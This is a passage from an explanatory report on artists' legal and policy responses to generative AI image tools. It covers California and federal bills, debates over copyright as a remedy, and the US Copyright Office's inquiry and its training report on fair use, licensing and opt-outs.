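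The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 412 throughout. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argued for the foundation that developers could not list every registered work they used, because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable catalogue to check against and some registrations include no publicly viewable copy. Large companies could hire lawyers to cope, while small developers might give up.

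Legislators amended the bill after Mullin wrote, and the final version addresses part of Mullin's objection. The owner would start the process by identifying the works, so a developer would not have to check its whole dataset against the register. But a developer cannot tell from a registration number what a picture looks like. The bill let developers ask for further information, as long as they did not demand a copy good enough to train on. A small or watermarked image might have been enough, and searching for one image is much more manageable than cataloguing everything. The cost to small developers is a fair concern, especially with penalties that grow daily.

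The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. In July the bill was delayed until 2026, which Mullin (2025) welcomed in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* as a victory for innovation. It cleared two Senate committees in June 2026, the second by 12 votes to none. The Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills to the state, stopped it on 13 August, although the Legislature's lawyers had marked it as not needing fiscal review. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) records that the committee held the bill but gives no reason. The session has since ended, so supporters will need to introduce a new bill.

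California does have a weaker law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data. From these summaries, an illustrator can learn which datasets a company used, but usually not whether a particular drawing is in them. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging even this law, and on 18 November 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continues, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

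### Federal bills on training and style

A federal disclosure law would avoid the doubt over whether states may pass one. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work. Like AB 412, the bill would give artists information rather than a right to consent or payment.

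The CREATOR Act, which three members of the House introduced in June 2026, would give visual artists a federal right against anyone who intentionally uses AI to impersonate their signature style for commercial gain. Artists could seek damages and demand that the imitation stop. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* describes exclusions for artistic influence, parody, fan work and general AI research.

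Adobe supports the CREATOR Act but also sells an image generator, Firefly. In her 2023 testimony, Ortiz criticised Adobe for training Firefly on stock contributors' pictures without letting them opt in. As Adobe describes it, the bill targets deliberate impersonation and does not restrict training, so it would not prevent this practice. It could still help an illustrator whose imitators sell pictures under the illustrator's name. Intent might be hard to prove if a user had typed only a general description.

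Neither bill is law. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Is copyright the right remedy?

Business lobbies opposed AB 412, but so did Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, which favour wider access to culture. Critics of strong copyright have long argued that it mainly benefits whoever can afford to enforce it. Micaela Mantegna's *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, extends that argument to AI. Individual artists can rarely sustain a lawsuit, and if rights holders win, publishers and other intermediaries may keep most of the money. Legal risk could also entrench the biggest AI companies, which, unlike smaller rivals, can promise to cover their customers' copyright liability.

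Mantegna also doubts that anyone could trace how much a single work contributed to a generated picture, which is a serious problem for the association's demand for payment on each generation. If a company generated a million pictures a day, paid a dollar for each and divided the money equally among LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, each entry would earn about six cents a year. Paying only the artists named in prompts would be easier, but it would leave out everyone else whose pictures trained the model.

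Zapata's point about studios strengthens the objection. If copyright law required a licence for training, a studio could license drawings its employees had made, and the employees would have no automatic right to a share of the fee. A union contract can protect employees without changing who owns the work. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won terms that prevent studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated.

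Freelance illustrators would struggle to do the same. Most have no union, and they may break competition law if they agree on prices together. Musicians have the same difficulty. A bill before Congress in 2023 would have exempted small and independent musicians from competition law so they could bargain collectively with AI developers. Mantegna mentions taxes and culture funds as other ways to compensate artists, but leaves them for later work. Copyright may therefore be the best tool for freelancers who own their pictures, even if it serves studio employees badly.

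The association has pursued labour protections as well as copyright. In 2022 it wanted limits on AI's share of the creative workforce, and it set aside $24,000 in its second-year budget for contractors to work on events and legislation with a labour focus. AB 412's listed supporters included the Writers Guild of America West and California's main labour federation, but no major film studio or record company, so it is hard to dismiss the bill as a project of large rights holders. A request for information is also far cheaper than a lawsuit. The alliance with the wider copyright industry is less comfortable, because the Copyright Alliance also represents large media companies. Like the artists, these companies want developers to pay, but they may disagree with the artists about who should receive the money.

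Artists who use AI have objected to the campaign on different grounds. Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023) presents a letter that a group of them wrote to Schumer and Congress that September. The signatories said that generators opened art to people without money, connections or full physical ability, and that critics wrongly described their work as theft. Creative Commons added that some had received death threats. The signatories also acknowledged that powerful companies often use technology to exploit artists, and asked for a place in the discussion rather than for a particular law. Two of them, Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis, had ties to the industry as founders of Runway.

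The association responds that it is "not anti-tech" and that artists could use generators trained on public-domain or licensed pictures. That makes agreement about future models possible. But disgorgement would delete the generators these artists already use, and the replacements might be more expensive or less capable.

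## What artists told the US Copyright Office and what it concluded

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers works, issues some regulations, studies questions of copyright law and advises Congress. It cannot decide a suit like *Andersen* or change the Copyright Act, and courts may disagree with its reading of the law. At best, the artists could get an official analysis for their lawyers to cite and legislators to act on.

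The Office has more direct power over registration, and it had already used that power in a way that suited the artists. The Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023) describes a graphic novel whose author had made the pictures with Midjourney. In February 2023 the Office registered the author's text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The next month it issued guidance telling all applicants to disclose AI-generated material that was more than trivial. A client who wants exclusive rights in a picture therefore has a practical reason to hire an illustrator.

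### From a town hall to a formal inquiry

On 2 November 2022 Ortiz hosted an online town hall for the Concept Art Association with two senior attorneys from the Office. Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis had written to the Office six days earlier, asking for guidance on what the law on generative AI should be. In December the Office replied that it planned a notice of inquiry, a formal request for public comments on listed questions.

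The U.S. Copyright Office launched its AI initiative on 16 March 2023. It explained the decision by citing the senators' letter as evidence of Congress's interest and the town hall as an example of the public's interest. This explanation is firmer evidence of influence than the association's own account of its lobbying, though the senators' letter alone might have been enough to prompt the initiative. The association also got a meeting with Shira Perlmutter, who leads the Office as Register of Copyrights.

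Nearly 90 people spoke at four listening sessions the Office held in April and May. Ortiz and Matthew Cunningham took part in the 2 May session on visual art. From the sessions and its other meetings, the Office learned that artists and performers feared imitation of their voices, likenesses and styles. It made such imitation one of the inquiry's four subjects, along with training, the copyright status of AI-generated material and liability for infringing outputs.

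The notice of inquiry followed on 30 August, with 34 numbered questions. Those that mattered most to illustrators were:

- When is training on copyrighted work without permission fair use?
- Should developers need an owner's agreement beforehand (opt-in), or is it enough to let owners object (opt-out)?
- Could owners license their work for training, individually or through a collective body?
- Should developers have to keep and disclose records of their training data, or notify the owners?
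- Who is liable if a generated picture infringes copyright?
- Should the law protect artists against AI imitation of their style?

The Office also asked whether people who do not own the copyright in their work, such as studio employees, should be able to object to training on it. Steven Zapata raised a similar problem with the FTC a few weeks later. Another question was whether a court should measure market harm by looking at sales of the particular work, the artist's whole body of work or the market for that general class of work. The answer matters a great deal to illustrators, because they may lose commissions to a generator even if it doesn't reproduce any of their pictures.

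### The comments

The Office received more than 10,000 comments and quoted many of them in its report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Ortiz wrote that developers had taken almost her entire body of work, and that of almost every artist she knew, "without our consent, credit or compensation". The Office cited her to support its finding that developers usually copy whole works, though her comment was about how many works they copied rather than how much of each. Her evidence seems more relevant to market harm, since a generator trained on most of an artist's pictures is probably better at replacing that artist.

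Several other comments were about this kind of harm. Bonnie Smith wrote that AI tools were threatening her ability to get work, and that the art she had posted to build a career could be taken at any time. Boni Alimagno argued that generators make artists compete with their own body of work. The Copyright Alliance, which the association had joined, made the legal argument that the harm often falls on a creator's whole output or on the wider market, and that courts should count it because it weakens the incentive to create.

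AI developers and their investors mostly argued that training is fair use. Stability AI called it "doubtful" that generative AI would be possible without that defence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that liability would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford licences. Adobe wrote that training uses pictures for the unprotected ideas and styles in them, such as how many fingers a hand has. Meta cited *Sega v. Accolade* to argue that copyright does not protect against competition from new works "of the same type".

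Public Knowledge, which is outside the industry, took a similar view of training. It argued that each work contributes very little to a dataset's overall value and that compiling a dataset is transformative. It also saw merit in opt-outs, which would let creators share work without fearing uses they objected to, while keeping everything else available by default. The artists objected to their work being available by default.

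### The reports on replicas and authorship

Part 1 of the Office's report, published in July 2024, dealt with digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. In a later summary, the Office said many commenters had also complained about imitation of style. Such an imitation can infringe copyright if it copies protected elements of a particular work.

Part 2 followed in January 2025 and, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI and Copyright*, covered the copyright status of AI-generated works and the requirement of human authorship. The Office warned against giving AI-generated material extra legal protection if large amounts of it crowd out human work. The artists had little to dispute, but denying copyright to generated pictures does not stop anyone from selling them or restrict how developers train the models.

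### The training report

The Office released Part 3 on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version". It first considered whether training involves copying that would infringe without a licence or a defence, and found that assembling a dataset clearly does. One professor had argued that the makers of LAION-5B never downloaded any pictures, only text about them. The Office cited LAION's own statement that it had downloaded the pictures and then discarded them, and discarding a copy does not undo the infringement.

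The Office accepted a limited version of the theory in *Andersen* that a model can itself be an infringing copy. It said this depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work. It compared the numbers inside a model to a JPEG file, which also stores a picture as numbers. A model might therefore be an infringing copy if it can reproduce one of Sarah Andersen's comics, but not merely because it learned from one. This is consistent with the results of the extraction studies.

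#### Purpose and character

The Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large, varied dataset "will often be transformative", but that how transformative it is depends on how people will use the model. Training for research is at the most transformative end of the scale. The least transformative end would include training an image model further on a popular animated series so that customers can generate its characters. Training a model to produce work for the same audience as the originals falls in between, and the Office called this use "at best, modestly transformative". Its example was music, but a generator sold to people who would otherwise commission illustrations seems to fit too.

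The U.S. Copyright Office also rejected a common defence, made by Anthropic and Google, that training analyses statistical patterns and has nothing to do with a work's expressive purpose. The Office replied that developers choose attractive pictures because they want attractive outputs. If they only wanted to show a model what the physical world looks like, they could use footage from street-view cars and security cameras. This is a strong point against image generators in particular, although such footage would teach a model nothing about the conventions of painting, which nobody owns.

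The other defence compares training to human learning. The Office observed that a student cannot rely on fair use to copy every book in a library. People also remember works imperfectly, while developers make perfect copies and use them to build a model that can produce new material at superhuman speed.

Lam had accused Midjourney of "laundering". Copyright owners used a related term, "data laundering", to describe companies funding a nonprofit to build a dataset and then training a commercial product on it. The Office said the financial relationships between the parties are relevant and that nonprofit status does not determine whether a use is commercial. Evidence that developers paid LAION could therefore help the artists.

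#### The works and the amount copied

The second factor favours illustrators, although prior publication weighs slightly against them. Several commenters noted that this factor rarely affects the result much.

On the third factor, copying whole pictures ordinarily weighs against fair use. The Office found such copying harder to justify for AI training than in the Google Books case, where Google had to scan entire books to make them searchable. But it accepted that developers may need to copy whole works on a huge scale for their models to perform as well as they do now. If the purpose is transformative and the developer effectively prevents the model from reproducing protected material, this factor may not count against the developer.

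Such precautions can include refusing to imitate living artists. The Office cited reported instructions telling ChatGPT not to create pictures in the style of artists who made their latest work after 1912. Midjourney's founder, by contrast, had publicised the list of artists' names.

#### Market harm

The Office expected the first and fourth fair use factors to carry considerable weight. It identified three kinds of market harm: lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing fees. Lost sales are the easiest to recognise, since a generator's near-copies can replace the originals.

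Judges Chhabria and Alsup later disagreed about the theory of market dilution. The Office's example was thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the novels used for training. The Office also applied the theory to style, reasoning that imitation "made possible by" training on an artist's work may harm that artist's market. The statute refers to the "effect" of the use on the potential market, and the Office saw no reason to read that word narrowly, though it acknowledged that the theory was "uncharted territory".

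This part of the report mattered most to illustrators, and it is also the most open to attack. The Office itself noted that harm must arise from an interest that copyright protects. In the Google Books case, a lost sale did not count if the reader had needed only a fact from the book, because copyright does not protect facts. It does not protect style either, so a developer can argue that sales lost to imitators should not count. The artists' best answer is that the harm comes from copying their pictures, which copyright does cover. But a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could also flood the market, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from using unlicensed ones. Imitation of a named artist is easier to trace to that artist's work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026), notes that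 neither dilution nor stylistic imitation appears in the Copyright Act, and that controlling case law has not clearly adopted either.

Lost licensing fees count as market harm only where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Stock photography has one, and the U.S. Copyright Office cited a report that Shutterstock had earned $104 million from AI licensing in a year. The Office reasoned that where obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome, there is no market to harm, and this factor may favour fair use. This is awkward for freelancers, because developers have a stronger case for not paying illustrators when it is harder to find and pay thousands of them separately.

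The Office declined to predict the outcome of any lawsuit. It thought noncommercial research that does not enable a model to reproduce works was likely to be fair use. It thought copying expressive works from pirate sources to produce unrestricted, competing content was unlikely to be fair use, at least when licences were reasonably available. Commercial image generators probably fall in the wide range between these two examples, where the outcome depends on the evidence in each case. They also produce competing content, but most of the pictures came from ordinary websites, and licences from individual artists were hard to arrange.

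### Licences and opt-outs

The Office agreed with copyright owners that requiring them to opt out is inconsistent with the principle of consent. But that principle applies only to uses that need permission, so if a court finds training to be fair use, the Office's position gives an artist no right to refuse.

The Office did not rule out opt-outs if Congress created an exception for AI training, but it wanted any opt-out system to be simple enough for people without legal or technical expertise. It considered company-by-company opt-outs too burdensome. It also rejected relying solely on robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated visitors what they may copy, because artists often do not control the sites where their pictures appear. Ortiz had raised similar objections in her Senate testimony two years earlier.

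The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now. It opposed compulsory licences, under which the law would let developers use works at a set price without asking. It suggested considering extended collective licensing if voluntary licensing failed for some kinds of work. Under that system, an authorised organisation negotiates for everyone in a field, including people who never joined, unless they opt out. The Graphic Artists Guild and other groups thought this might suit visual artists. Illustrators whom developers would never approach individually could get paid, but the system would not follow the opt-in rule that the association wanted.

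The U.S. Copyright Office also encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance on competition law, including the benefit of an exemption for collective licensing. This could help freelance illustrators bargain together.

The table compares the Office's positions with the requests in the association's fundraising appeal and Ortiz's testimony, and with artists' complaints to the Office about style.

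| What artists wanted | The Office's position |
|---|---|
| Copyright for human authors only | Agreed, and already applied this rule to registration |
| Opt-in for training | Agreed in principle, but only where training is not fair use |
| Payment for past and future use | Preferred negotiated licences and set no rates |
| Disclosure of training data | Left transparency to a planned Part 4 |
| A new right to sue over training without consent | Considered existing law able to deal with the issue |
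| Deletion of models trained without permission | Did not recommend it |
| Protection against style mimicry | Copyright does not cover style, but mimicry may count as market harm |

The artists had much more success with the interpretation of existing law than with new legislation. The Office explained its caution about legislation by citing the growth of voluntary licensing and a "lack of stakeholder support for any statutory change". Most copyright owners and technology companies did oppose compulsory licensing, but the phrase is misleading about artists' views on legislation generally, because Ortiz had asked Congress in 2023 to change the law.

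### Perlmutter's dismissal and the status of the report

President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, less than a day before the Office released the training report, and dismissed Perlmutter a day after it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025). Because Hayden was dismissed before the release, the administration may already have been planning wider changes at the Library, though the timing could also suggest that the report led to Perlmutter's dismissal. The Office said it had released the report early in response to interest from Congress and others.

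Perlmutter challenged her dismissal in a case about who may remove the Register. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed her to lead the Office while the case continued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order (Mount, 2026, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*). The administration then argued in the D.C. Circuit that a Supreme Court decision protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, did not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office during the appeal (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

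In May 2025 the Office promised a final version of the training report "in the near future" and expected no substantive changes. More than a year later, after the Supreme Court's order, Lowenstein Sandler still knew only of the pre-publication version, but thought Perlmutter's continued tenure could lead to formal publication. Courts can already adopt the report's reasoning if they find it convincing. A final version might persuade them more easily, but it would not bind them. If Perlmutter loses her case before the Office issues a final version, her successor could revise the report or leave it unfinished.
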